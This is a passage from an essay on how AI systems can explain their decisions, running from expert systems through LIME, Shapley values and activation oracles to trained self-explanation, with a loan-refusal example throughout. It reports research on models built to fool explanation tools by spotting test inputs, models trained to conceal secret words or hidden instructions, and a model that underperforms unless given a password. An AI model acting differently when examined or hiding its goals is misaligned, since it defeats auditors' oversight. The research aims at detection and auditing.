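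William Swartout's approach was to preserve the reasons that go into writing a program. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), he worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Patients with too much calcium in their blood are more sensitive to the drug, so the advisor set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if the calcium level was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously. It could describe this step in English, but not the reason for it. High calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous irregular heartbeat. The programmers had used this knowledge to write the step but left it out of the code. Swartout compares the result to a recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing why it includes baking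 powder.

In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the advisor and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how it calculated a value, which the program could explain. Others asked for justifications, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing a dose. Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

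His new system, XPLAIN, used an automatic programmer to rewrite the advisor. He gave it facts about digitalis and the heart, together with principles of treatment, such as lowering the dose when something makes the drug more dangerous. The automatic programmer started from an abstract goal and broke it into smaller steps until it had working code. It also kept a record of these steps, which linked the code to the facts and principles behind it. When a physician asked about a step, XPLAIN found it in the record and put the justification into English. The system reproduced major portions of the original advisor. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) judged its explanations superior, though he was evaluating his own system.

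XPLAIN's advantage comes from its record, which exists only because people supplied the reasons at the start. Training a neural network can also leave a record, but it would mostly show that each weight change reduced the error on past cases, and it would not show why late payments predict default.

### An agent that replays its decisions

Johnson (1994) describes Debrief, a system that finds reasons for a simulated fighter pilot's decisions, in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*. He built it into the pilot, which ran on Soar, an architecture based on Allen Newell's theory of human cognition. Soar consists of rules that a program running on it cannot inspect, so Debrief has to learn about the pilot's decisions by experiment. Johnson calls this restriction deliberate and relates it to people's difficulty in introspecting on their own memory.

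Suppose a user asks why the pilot started using its weapons. Debrief first retrieves the situation at that moment from a memory it built during the mission. It then reruns the decision in that situation, with the flight simulator disconnected so that no weapons fire. If the pilot makes the same choice, Debrief removes one feature of the situation and reruns the decision. If the choice now changes, the removed feature mattered.

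In Johnson's example, Debrief needed seven such replays. It used two to establish that the unknown aircraft mattered and five to identify what mattered about it, including that it was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also lists flying closer as an action the pilot might have taken in slightly different circumstances. The user can then ask why the pilot believed that the rules allowed an attack. The answer is that the pilot had electronically identified the aircraft as hostile and had received confirmation from a surveillance plane.

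Debrief stores what it finds as new rules, so it needs fewer replays to explain similar decisions later. It also leaves out program details that would mean little to a pilot. A full trace would list all of the more than 6,000 rules that fire in a typical mission.

The same method would distinguish the bank's two scorers. Removing the late payments would reverse the credit-record scorer's decision, while only a different address would reverse the postcode scorer's. The explanation would therefore match the real cause in both cases.

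Removing one feature at a time can also miss a reason. Suppose the credit-record scorer deducted another 50 points for a past bankruptcy, and our applicant had one. She would score 0. Without the late payments she would score 40, without the short history 30 and without the bankruptcy 50. All of these are below 70, so no single feature would seem to matter. Johnson also reports that Debrief may overlook a reason that consists in the absence of something. For example, if a lender refuses people with no rental history, Debrief could miss that reason. Programmers can avoid this by recording the missing item as "unknown".

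Johnson tested Debrief with fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve. He reports that they found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behavior, but he gives no figures. The pilots often asked about the agent's beliefs, so he added explanations of those too.

Debrief is the best example here of an architecture that helps a system explain itself, because it needs both a memory of past situations and a way to rerun decisions without acting on them. But Johnson writes that the technique is not specific to Soar, and little of it depends on what the decision-maker is made of. A neural network could replace the pilot's rules if its inputs had names. The names are essential because, to use Debrief with a new program, a developer has to specify which features of the program's working memory are relevant to explanations and which decisions it should be able to explain.

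### A workspace for learned networks

In a network that learns from raw data, nobody has named the features. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a proposal for such networks in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017). A prior is an assumption that a learning system starts with before it sees any data. Bengio's version relies on two states:

hₜ = F(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

At each time t, the network combines its new input x with its previous state to form h, a large set of values that represents everything it has available. A process C then uses attention, with some randomness z, to select a few elements of h. These form c, which Bengio calls the conscious state. The rest of the network uses c in later perception and decisions. The idea comes from theories in which human consciousness is a global workspace, a small shared store whose contents are available to many processes and to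 speech.

Bengio assumes that many useful statements about the world involve only a few high-level variables, as sentences do. "Applicants with late payments and short credit histories often default" involves three. If training pushed a network to make predictions from such small sets, the variables it learned might come to resemble the concepts that people put into words. A system could then explain a decision by describing its conscious state, c. Bengio himself notes the link to language, though he thinks a conscious state might contain more than a sentence could easily express.

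The paper reported no experiments. Bengio and his colleagues later built networks using related ideas. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), groups of units compete to handle each input and exchange only a little information. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), specialized modules compete to write to a small shared memory, which then sends its contents to all of them. The experiments in both papers mainly measured how well the networks performed and whether they still worked under new conditions, and did not test whether a network could give the reasons for a decision.

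The proposal also doesn't guarantee explanations in named concepts, because an element of c could represent some mixture of payment dates and income rather than "late payments". Concept bottleneck models avoid this problem by making a network decide through concepts that people have named. Researchers have since reported a kind of workspace in a language model.

### What the human case can prove

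Loan officers show that a human-like architecture running on neurons can be enough to explain decisions in domain terms, but not that a system needs one. XPLAIN could justify a drug dose without imitating a physician's mind, and FICO's constrained networks supply reason codes without any memory or planning.

It is also uncertain whether architecture makes the difference in people. In its favor, a loan officer who can explain a refusal usually can't explain how she recognized the applicant's face. Neurons do both jobs, so the units alone cannot determine which of her judgments she can explain. But Clancey's physicians presumably had much the same mental architecture, and they could justify some of their rules and not others, so what they had learned and still remembered must have mattered too. Loan officers have likewise spent years learning the vocabulary of lending and giving reasons to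 other people. Even the architecture may be partly a result of learning, since Sloman thinks that its higher layers develop over many years in humans. The human case therefore does not separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

An officer's explanation shows that a neural system can explain itself, but applying the argument to machines requires the further assumption that a given artificial network can support the same organization. That assumption may not hold, because biological neurons are far more complicated than the units of an artificial network, and brains may not adjust their connections by gradient descent.

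The argument also depends on officers knowing their own reasons, but experiments on how people misreport their reasons cast doubt on this. An officer swayed by the postcode might sincerely write "late payments" in the letter.

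## The view that an explanation can be added to any system

Experts often explain a decision without remembering exactly how they made it. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) describes how they reconstruct an account from a partial memory of the problem and other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom to reconstruct may be part of why human explanations are so good. If an explanation does not have to come from the process that made the decision, engineers could add an explanatory layer to any finished system, whether a neural network or a set of rules.

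### A separate program that rebuilds the reasons

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) applied this idea to programs. They argued that users need more than a trace like MYCIN's, because a good explanation often has to reorganize the reasoning and add information to support the result. They therefore used a separate problem-solving program to produce explanations.

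Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), describe how the method works. The expert system runs unchanged and reaches its conclusion. The explainer then searches its own store of domain knowledge for a causal chain from the input data to that conclusion. For our loan applicant, the chain might be:

late payments and a short history → trouble with recent debts and no earlier record to offset it → high risk of default → refusal

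The bank's scorer contains none of the middle steps, but the explainer can supply them. Wick thought this could also improve the original system, because trying to justify a rule learned from experience might reveal exceptions to it. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) used the method to explain plans for machining parts without a record of how the planning program had arrived at them.

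The danger is that the rebuilt chain of reasoning differs from the real one, as it would if the postcode scorer had made the decision. Wick's explainer takes some elements from the expert system's actual reasoning, but the connections it adds between them need only be plausible. Some people would accept the result as a justification, even if it does not describe what caused the decision.

Barzilay and colleagues made the more practical objection that, to find its chain, the explainer has to repeat much of the reasoning the expert system has already done. They proposed a second description of the domain, written only for communication, which the expert system fills in while it reasons. They built one for a program that advises software engineers on security. In the program's own rules, a single relation links a defense, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that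 damage, and whatever would cancel the defense. The description for users has only "defense prevents damage". Because the expert system fills in the details itself, the explanation still reflects how the system reasoned.

This works if the system has rules that can fill in such a description, but a trained network usually has none. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, concludes from the history of expert systems that explanation should be part of a system's design, "not a bolt-on".

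In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati and colleagues (2021) argue that an AI system should be given a symbolic interface however it works internally. They leave open whether a machine needs symbols for its own reasoning, but argue that people need them to communicate. In fields that people designed, such as lending, they expect people to want to give advice and receive explanations in the same explicit terms.

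To build such an interface, engineers have to connect each word to something the system can detect. For example, they might train a classifier to tell bank records with late payments from those without. The classifier will sometimes be wrong, so any explanation that relies on it is uncertain. If the vocabulary lacks the concept that decided the case, someone has to add a term for it. The interface therefore still requires domain concepts, even though it removes the need for a symbolic reasoner.

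### Questioning a model from the outside

The simplest explanation layers need no access to a model's workings. They feed it cases, record its outputs and look for a pattern, so they work equally well on a network, a decision tree or a program that a lender has bought and cannot inspect. In a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Jung and Bracke describe using this approach on a machine-learning model of mortgage defaults, which they built with data on 6 million UK mortgages. For a single borrower, the approach might show that the high price of the house drove the prediction.

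One way to summarize the pattern is to extract rules or a tree. Researchers were already extracting simple state machines from neural networks in the early 1990s, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount in their history of the field. In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, which grows a decision tree that imitates a trained network. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data, because every split divides the past cases into smaller groups. TREPAN can invent more cases and ask the network how it would classify them. It decides which branch to extend next by calculating

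reach × (1 − fidelity)

for each endpoint of the tree. Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive there, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. TREPAN therefore works first on common cases that the tree gets wrong.

Our two scorers agree on every case in the bank's files, so TREPAN needs its invented cases to tell them apart. If it invents an applicant who lives in that postcode and has always paid on time, the postcode scorer will refuse the loan and the credit-record scorer will approve it. The extracted tree can then show which program the bank is using. But if a network's behavior is complicated, the tree has to be either large or inaccurate.

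LIME avoids this by explaining one decision at a time. As Preece describes it, LIME alters the input, observes how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results. For a photograph, it hides patches of similar pixels. For our applicant, a simplified version would find the numbers a, b and c that minimize

sum of π × (score − a − bL − cS)²

over altered copies of the application. L and S stand for the two marks, as before. The weight π is larger for copies that resemble the real applicant.

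There are only four possible combinations, with scores of 100, 80, 90 and 50. Suppose the real applicant has weight 1, the copies with one mark removed ½ each, and the copy with neither mark ¼. The best-fitting straight-line formula then assigns about −33 points to late payments and −23 to the short history. If all four cases count equally, the figures are −30 and −20, and if the copy with neither mark is left out, they are −40 and −30. The applicant and the scorer are the same each time, but the figures change because a straight-line formula cannot represent the extra penalty for having both marks, so the best fit depends on how the cases are weighted.

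### Shapley values and counterfactuals

Shapley values divide the lost points between the two marks by a fixed rule. The program starts with a reference applicant, here one with neither mark, and adds our applicant's marks one at a time. It does this in every possible order and, for each mark, averages the points lost when that mark is added.

| Order | Lost to late payments | Lost to short history |
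|---|---|---|
| Late payments added first | 20 | 30 |
| Short history added first | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The Shapley values are therefore −30 for late payments and −20 for the short history. They add up to −50, the difference between our applicant's score and the reference applicant's. For the postcode scorer, with a reference applicant who lives elsewhere, the same calculation would assign −50 to the address and zero to both marks, so it can distinguish the two programs without access to their internal workings.

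Ten inputs can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. These orders involve only 1,024 different combinations of inputs, but that number doubles with each additional input, so programs for large models use approximations or shortcuts. SHAP is a widely used family of such methods.

A counterfactual explanation is more practical because it identifies the smallest change that would have altered the decision. For our applicant, removing either mark would have been enough.

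She could not have worked this out from the Shapley values. If she took −20 to mean that a longer history would gain her 20 points, she would expect a score of 70, but she would get 80. Removing the late payments would gain her 40 points, not 30. The Shapley values divide the penalty for the combination between the two marks, but removing either mark removes that whole penalty. Both accounts are correct, but she needs the counterfactual to decide what to do next. Even then, she cannot lengthen her credit history quickly.

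### From values to reason codes

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies the method to American refusal notices, using a version called Baseline Shapley that compares an applicant with a chosen reference, as in the calculation above. Real credit models usually predict a probability of default, but the paper recommends working with the logarithm of the odds instead, the scale on which lenders typically fit such models.

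The rest works much like FICO's lookup of reasons, except that the bank ranks the inputs by how much they hurt the applicant. Our applicant's letter would list late payments first, with 30 points, and then "Insufficient credit experience", with 20.

But someone has to choose the reference, and the choice can change the letter. The bank also approves people with a short history and no late payments, who score 90. Our applicant scores 40 points lower than one of them, and all 40 points are attributed to her late payments. Her short history gets zero because both applicants have one, so the letter would not mention it. Compared with an approved applicant who has late payments and a long history, she scores 30 points lower, and all 30 are attributed to her short history.

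*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the sums are exactly right whichever reference a bank uses, so correct sums don't show that the reference was appropriate. A bank can average over many approved applicants, but then it has to decide how much weight to give each one.

The paper identifies a further problem with naming the reason, which is that lenders often group related inputs. A group may include a borrower's credit-card balance, her credit limit and the share of the limit she has used, and a large value for the group doesn't establish which of these the letter should name. The values of the separate inputs generally don't add up to the value of the group, so the bank can't simply use their total instead. A phrase such as "a problem with your credit cards" might not be specific enough for the American rules.

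### When explanations disagree

LIME and Shapley values often give different explanations of the same decision. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in 2022. They found that popular methods often gave different results for which inputs mattered most, in what order, and even whether an input had raised or lowered the prediction. The practitioners they studied had no principled way to resolve these conflicts and tended to rely on personal preference or habit. A lender could exploit this by running several methods and sending whichever explanation was easiest to defend.

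Tests of faithfulness also give conflicting results, so they do not settle the matter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several. A sufficiency test keeps only the stated reasons and checks whether they still produce the result. A comprehensiveness test removes the stated reasons and checks whether the result goes away.

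Suppose a different lender deducts 50 points for a bankruptcy or a court judgment, but only once if an applicant has both, and 20 points for late payments. An applicant with all three loses 70 points. If the letter has room for a single reason, the tests favor different ones:

| Reason given | Points lost with that mark alone | Points regained by removing only that mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 50 | 0 |
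| Late payments | 20 | 20 |

Bankruptcy is a better explanation than late payments on the sufficiency test, because it produces most of the loss by itself, but a worse one on the comprehensiveness test, because removing it changes nothing while the judgment remains.

Defenders of these methods can reply that the answers conflict only if they are meant to answer the same question. "What would have produced most of this result?" and "what could I change?" are both reasonable questions. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for faithfulness leaves such choices open, and that an explanation's purpose and the rules governing it can settle some of them. They examine a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in a notice. The procedure ranks possible lists of a fixed length by their average Baseline Shapley contribution. The law and the form of the notice support some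 of the bank's choices, but others still lack a justification.

This reply works best when someone fixes the question in advance. If a regulator specified the reference applicant and the method, a lender could not pick the most convenient explanation after seeing the results. Disagreement also matters less when the main drivers are stable. In the mortgage study, Jung and Bracke found that a simple model and a complex one had very similar main drivers overall, except for a few such as the interest rate. They still conclude that any explanation of how a complex model works will be approximate.

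### Models that behave differently under questioning

A more serious objection is that a model's maker can make the layer produce misleading explanations. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to do this with LIME and SHAP, which both run a model on altered copies of real cases. Many of these copies look unlike anything in the real data, so Slack's team built programs that detected them. The programs made biased decisions about real people but applied a harmless rule to the artificial cases, and the explanations often reflected the harmless rule.

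A lender could do the same by refusing everyone from one district while judging odd-looking test cases on their payment records. An honest lender may face a milder form of the problem. No real applicant has had both "no credit accounts" and "five late payments", so the model's answer to a test case that combines them may be close to arbitrary.

Auditors can respond by testing only realistic alternatives, such as pairs of actual applicants who differ in few respects. This makes the artificial cases harder to detect, but it leaves some questions with no answer in the data. In our bank's files, nobody outside the postcode has both marks, so no real pair could separate the effect of living there from the effect of having both marks. An auditor with access to the program could look for the switch.

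Experts do not reliably notice bad explanations. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reports an experiment by Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft. They asked 11 of the company's AI professionals to examine a model of people's incomes with two popular tools that chart which inputs matter. The tools helped some participants spot missing data, but many misread the charts and became too confident in the model, even when the researchers had altered the charts to make no sense. In a follow-up survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals, many were willing to rely on the charts while admitting they did not understand the mathematics.

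### Matching a network's activity to concepts

Other layers read a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. In principle this can reveal information that querying the network from the outside would miss, and it can help with photographs and other inputs whose parts have no useful names.

de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), tested this with drawings of trains. They trained three networks, each on 25,000 images, to recognize a different type of train, and each was about 99 percent accurate. The training labels recorded only whether an image showed the type in question. Separately, the researchers wrote an ontology, a set of concepts with logical rules that connect them. For example:

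- A train with at least two long wagons, or at least three wagons of any length, is a long train.
- A train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train.
- A train that is both is a long freight train.
- All passenger trains and long freight trains are of type B.

Next they trained small "mapping networks" to detect each concept from the large network's activations. Training and validation took only about 1,000 labeled images and left the original network unchanged. The mapping networks worked best for concepts relevant to the large network's task. None of the three large networks' tasks depended on whether a wagon had an open roof, and the researchers could not extract that concept from any of them. Some concepts could be detected from very few activations. In one network, four of 10,480 activations were enough to identify "war trains" with 99.3 percent accuracy.

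A logic program then produced the explanation by searching for the smallest set of facts and rules that implied the network's answer. For one image that the network classified as type B, the mapping networks identified the train as long and as a freight train, but not as a passenger train. The explanation was that the train was of type B because it was a long freight train. In tests on 1,000 images for each of the three networks, all the justifications for an image were correct in 85.5, 94.2 and 90.6 percent of cases.

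In this experiment, a justification was "correct" if the mapping networks had identified its concepts correctly, whether or not the network being explained had used them to decide. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite write that their justifications don't necessarily represent how the networks reached their outputs, and compare them to reasons that people work out only when someone asks. The method is still more than a guess from the outside, because it shows that the information was available inside the network.

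The task is also easier with the trains than it would be with lending, because the researchers designed the images, knew the correct rules and wrote a vocabulary that fitted both. They expect that in a less controlled setting, missing concepts and detection errors would lead to wrong or inconsistent justifications, or none at all.

### Asking a second model

Researchers can train a language model to answer any question about another model's activations, instead of training one detector for each concept. Pan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of tasks and tested them on problems unlike those in their training.

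An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model that it will examine. To use it, researchers run the original model on some text and record its activations at one layer. They then give the oracle a question with placeholder symbols, and add the recorded activations at those positions:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here, h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and |h| and |v| are their lengths. The formula rescales v to the length of h so that an unusually large activation does not overwhelm the oracle. The oracle then answers in ordinary words.

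Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions the original model had received, such as which tone to adopt. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it had to produce the words just before or after a passage, given only the passage's activations.

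They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle identified the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. For models that followed a hidden instruction while concealing it, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. In both tests the oracle needed only one question, while the earlier methods used procedures that researchers had tuned by hand for each task. In two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle matched or beat the best methods that used only inputs and outputs.

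These are gains over other methods, but an oracle that misses the secret word in 79 percent of cases would be a poor basis for a refusal letter. Its answers are also hard to check. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may reconstruct the original model's input text and base its answer on that. An oracle for a loan model might recover "two late payments" from the activations and then give the reason a person would guess from the same form. The secret-word test partly answers this objection, because the word never appeared in the text.

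Oracles can also fail to report something that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between the information activations contain and the information an oracle can put into words, and finds that further training can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle never mentions the postcode, an auditor can't conclude that the postcode played no part. An oracle's answers can also be too generic to check, as about half of the free-text answers were in an evaluation cited in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026).

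Some of these faults may be temporary. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes using better training conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions at once. Another remedy, which reduces invented answers, is to ask the same question several times and keep an answer only if enough replies agree. But an oracle that guesses from the application form could make the same guess every time, so agreement doesn't rule out guessing. Some researchers instead train models to describe themselves, so no second model is needed.

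### Writing the explanation in prose

The reasons for a decision have to be put into words, whatever method finds them. MIT Technology Review describes a program by Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl that learned to do this from people. It explained the moves of a neural network that had learned to play Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. Ehsan and Riedl recorded people talking about their choices as they played, then adapted a language-translation network to translate moves in the game into reasons. It produced sentences such as "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck".

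These sentences are easy to follow, but they come from what human players said about their own moves. The playing network may have moved left for some other reason, or because of a pattern that has no name. Riedl makes a similar point about the commentators on a match played by the Go program AlphaGo. They discussed what the program was seeing and thinking. Riedl says it didn't work that way, though he found the commentary essential for understanding the match. Ehsan adds that a stated reason can be useful because it makes people reflect, even if they disagree with it. That may be enough for a spectator, but a refused applicant who acts on the reason needs it to be the true one.

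Engineers can give a language model better evidence by including the Shapley values when they ask it for a letter. For our applicant, it would receive −30 for late payments and −20 for a short history. A good letter would name both and put late payments first. But the model might also write that she "missed payments because her income was unstable, which suggests that she has borrowed too much". Neither number measures her income or the size of her debts. The added claims make the letter more convincing because readers expect a story in which one thing leads to another. These claims may even be true of most people who pay late.

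Another program can catch many of these errors by comparing every factor the letter mentions, the order of the factors and the direction of each effect with the table of values. It would flag the unstable income, and it would also flag a claim that the short history had helped. Phrases that connect the facts are harder to check. For example, the letter might say, "You paid late, so we doubted that you would repay." A Shapley value shows only that late payments lowered the score, not that the lender or the model had this doubt.

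A stricter solution is to let the program choose only among sentences that people wrote in advance. FICO's analysts write such sentences for the hidden units of their networks. The letter will be duller and the program won't be able to answer follow-up questions, but the letter will contain no invented causes. Neither solution can correct the values in the table. If the bank picks an approved applicant with a short history as its reference, the letter will give late payments as the only reason, and this will match the table.

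## The view that a network can learn to explain itself

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text by training on a vast collection of human writing. That writing includes refusal letters and medical case notes, so the model learns the vocabulary of many fields and how people give reasons. If someone asks why a bank might refuse our applicant, the model's answer will mention late payments and a short credit history, although nobody built in a component for explaining. But people usually give these reasons, and a model that relied on the postcode to decide could just as easily produce the same answer.

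Some researchers think that further training can close this gap. A network trained on cases to make decisions might learn to explain them by training on true accounts of how it made them. Barez and colleagues count this approach among six main orientations in research on the inner workings of networks. Belinda Li makes the fullest case for it in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026). Li imagines a user asking a language model why it diagnosed a patient with acid reflux. If tests showed that the user's suggestion had influenced the diagnosis, the model should report this, and training can reward it for doing so.

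To train a model to explain its decisions, researchers first establish what drives some of them. They write each finding as a question and a correct answer, then fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights further to make the correct answers more probable. Finally, they ask the model about decisions that were not in the training examples. The hard part is knowing the correct answers, and one solution is to plant the reasons in the model beforehand.

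### Planting the reasons

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used 100 characters who each make one type of decision. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute the researchers drew a random weight ω between −100 and +100, and the character always picks the option with the higher score:

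score = ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + … + ω₅a₅

Each a is the option's value on one attribute, converted to a common scale. Suppose a character choosing a loan has a weight of −80 for the interest rate and +30 for flexible repayment. If the other attributes are equal, a loan with values of 0.6 and 0.9 scores −48 + 27 = −21. It loses to a loan with values of 0.2 and 0.3, which scores −16 + 9 = −7.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The examples contained the options and the choice but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to state how heavily they weighted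 each attribute. The models could not look back at their choices to work this out.

The researchers next trained the models to report on themselves, using the planted weights of 50 characters as the correct answers. They tested the models on the other 50 characters, then swapped the two halves.

| Correlation between stated weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
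| After learning from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained decisions, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained decisions, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At a correlation of 0.54, the stated weights account for about 29 percent of the variation in the real ones, and at 0.74 they account for about 55 percent. The best correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

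The random weights make this design strong. A character was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them, so a model that gave sensible-sounding reasons would often be wrong, as it would be about the postcode scorer. The original models' correlations were near zero, which confirms that common sense helped little.

The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence. They cover 100 new characters with no planted preferences. When a model chooses between cereals for Jean Valjean, for example, it relies on general beliefs about what he would like, and it could state those beliefs without any information about how it decides. Training improved these reports too, but some of the gain may come from practice in expressing preferences as numbers.

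Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspected. Fine-tuning on choices may have taught the models to state matching weights as a side effect. Plunkett's team built on an earlier experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, which leaves the same possibility open. Betley's team fine-tuned models on risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example had described them that way.

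Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, developed a general method for training models to describe behaviors planted in them. They fine-tuned many copies of one language model, giving each a known habit. One group of copies answered math questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make each copy it was attached to describe its own habit. They tested the adapter on copies left out of its training, so it could not have memorized their descriptions. An auditor might one day attach such an adapter to a lender's model and ask about the model's habits. But the adapter learned from habits that people had thought to plant, and an unusual reliance on one postcode might not resemble any of them.

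### Learning from experiments on the network

When nobody has planted the reasons, researchers can find them by experiment. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a network's workings:

- What kind of text activates this internal feature? A feature here is a pattern in the activations that another program has extracted. The correct answers were descriptions that an automated method had already produced.
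- How would the output change if activations from another text replaced some of the network's own? For example, the network completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers insert activations from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer becomes "Italy".
- How would the answer change without this part of the input? The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice exam questions, then removed it and ran the network again.

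The explanations the models learned are therefore predictions about experiments. A correct answer to the second or third question has to state whether the output would change and what the new output would be. The researchers trained two openly available models of similar size, Qwen and Llama, to answer these questions about Qwen.

| Model answering questions about Qwen | Replaced activations, % correct | Removed hint, % correct |
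|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

About half of the hints in the dataset changed Qwen's answer. Before training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time, even though it had the vocabulary to describe a hint's influence.

A close resemblance between the explainer and the network it explains appears to matter more than whether they are the same model. Qwen's lead over Llama seems to show that a model has better access to its own workings than an outsider has, but the results for features are mixed. Llama's descriptions of its own features scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the existing descriptions, against 70 for Qwen's descriptions of the same features. But a slightly older version of Llama scored 77. A much larger Llama scored only 64, which rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a component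 to translate between the two models' activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such an advantage follows from the architecture. A network's activations are already in the form it uses, while another model has to learn to translate them. They therefore don't regard the advantage as evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. Li agrees about the translation but treats it as a practical benefit, because a model that doesn't have to learn it can learn from fewer examples. In the experiments with features, Llama reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores, depending on the measure, with 0.8 percent of the training data. Qwen reached 24 to 66 percent.

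*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* similarly argues that little training is needed. Its method inserts activations into a question, as with activation oracles, but puts the question to the same model that produced the activations. Without training, the answers sometimes sound sensible but are entirely made up. An adapter with a few thousand numbers, trained on patterns with known descriptions, makes them more reliable.

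Li and colleagues kept the network under study fixed and trained a copy of it to do the explaining. Training changes the copy, so strictly speaking it describes its former self, and calling this self-explanation is not quite accurate. Activation oracles also begin as copies, so the same caveat applies to them, and the two methods are more similar than their names suggest.

### When the network changes

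The difference between a copy and the original model would be serious in practice. A bank might test its model in January and train it to explain what the tests found. Training on explanations can change how the model decides, so by February it might be fluently and accurately describing decisions it no longer makes. The obvious remedy is to repeat the tests throughout training, which takes a lot of computation.

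Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this may not always be necessary. They asked Qwen questions of the form "If the cue were removed, how would your answer change?" In one task the cue was a hint about an exam answer. Another task used posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, and the cue was whether the model saw the story in the first or third person. In a third, the cue was the user's stated role, which could affect whether the model refused a request. The researchers took the correct answers from the model's behavior before training and never updated them. Training then minimized

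explanation error + λ × change in behavior

The second term penalizes the model for answering ordinary questions differently from before. It reduces the drift in behavior without stopping it entirely.

Suppose the original model answered A to an exam question with the hint and B without it. The fixed label is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B with or without the hint, so the label is out of date. Guo and colleagues looked at cases like this, where the correct explanation of the model's current behavior differs from that of its original behavior. The trained model's explanation matched its current behavior in 79 percent of these cases in the hint task, 82 percent in the conduct task and 63 percent in the refusal task.

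One possible reason is that the new behavior was easier to describe. To check this for the hint task, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on explanations of the changed model. This copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5 percent of the time, compared with about 88 percent for the changed model explaining itself.

They also looked for a cause inside the network by transferring activations between pairs of prompts and measuring the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across the positions they tested, which suggests that the model uses some of the same internal processing for answering and explaining. In a model trained without the penalty on changes in behavior, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations fitted the model's old behavior better than its current behavior.

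The labels do not have to come from the same model. When Guo and colleagues used only labels from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's on just 53 percent of examples, Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behavior best, although their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent. This is hard to reconcile with another experiment, in which they deliberately made some labels wrong and the effect appeared only if at least 70 percent of the labels were right about the model's current behavior. They acknowledge that their account of when the effect occurs is incomplete.

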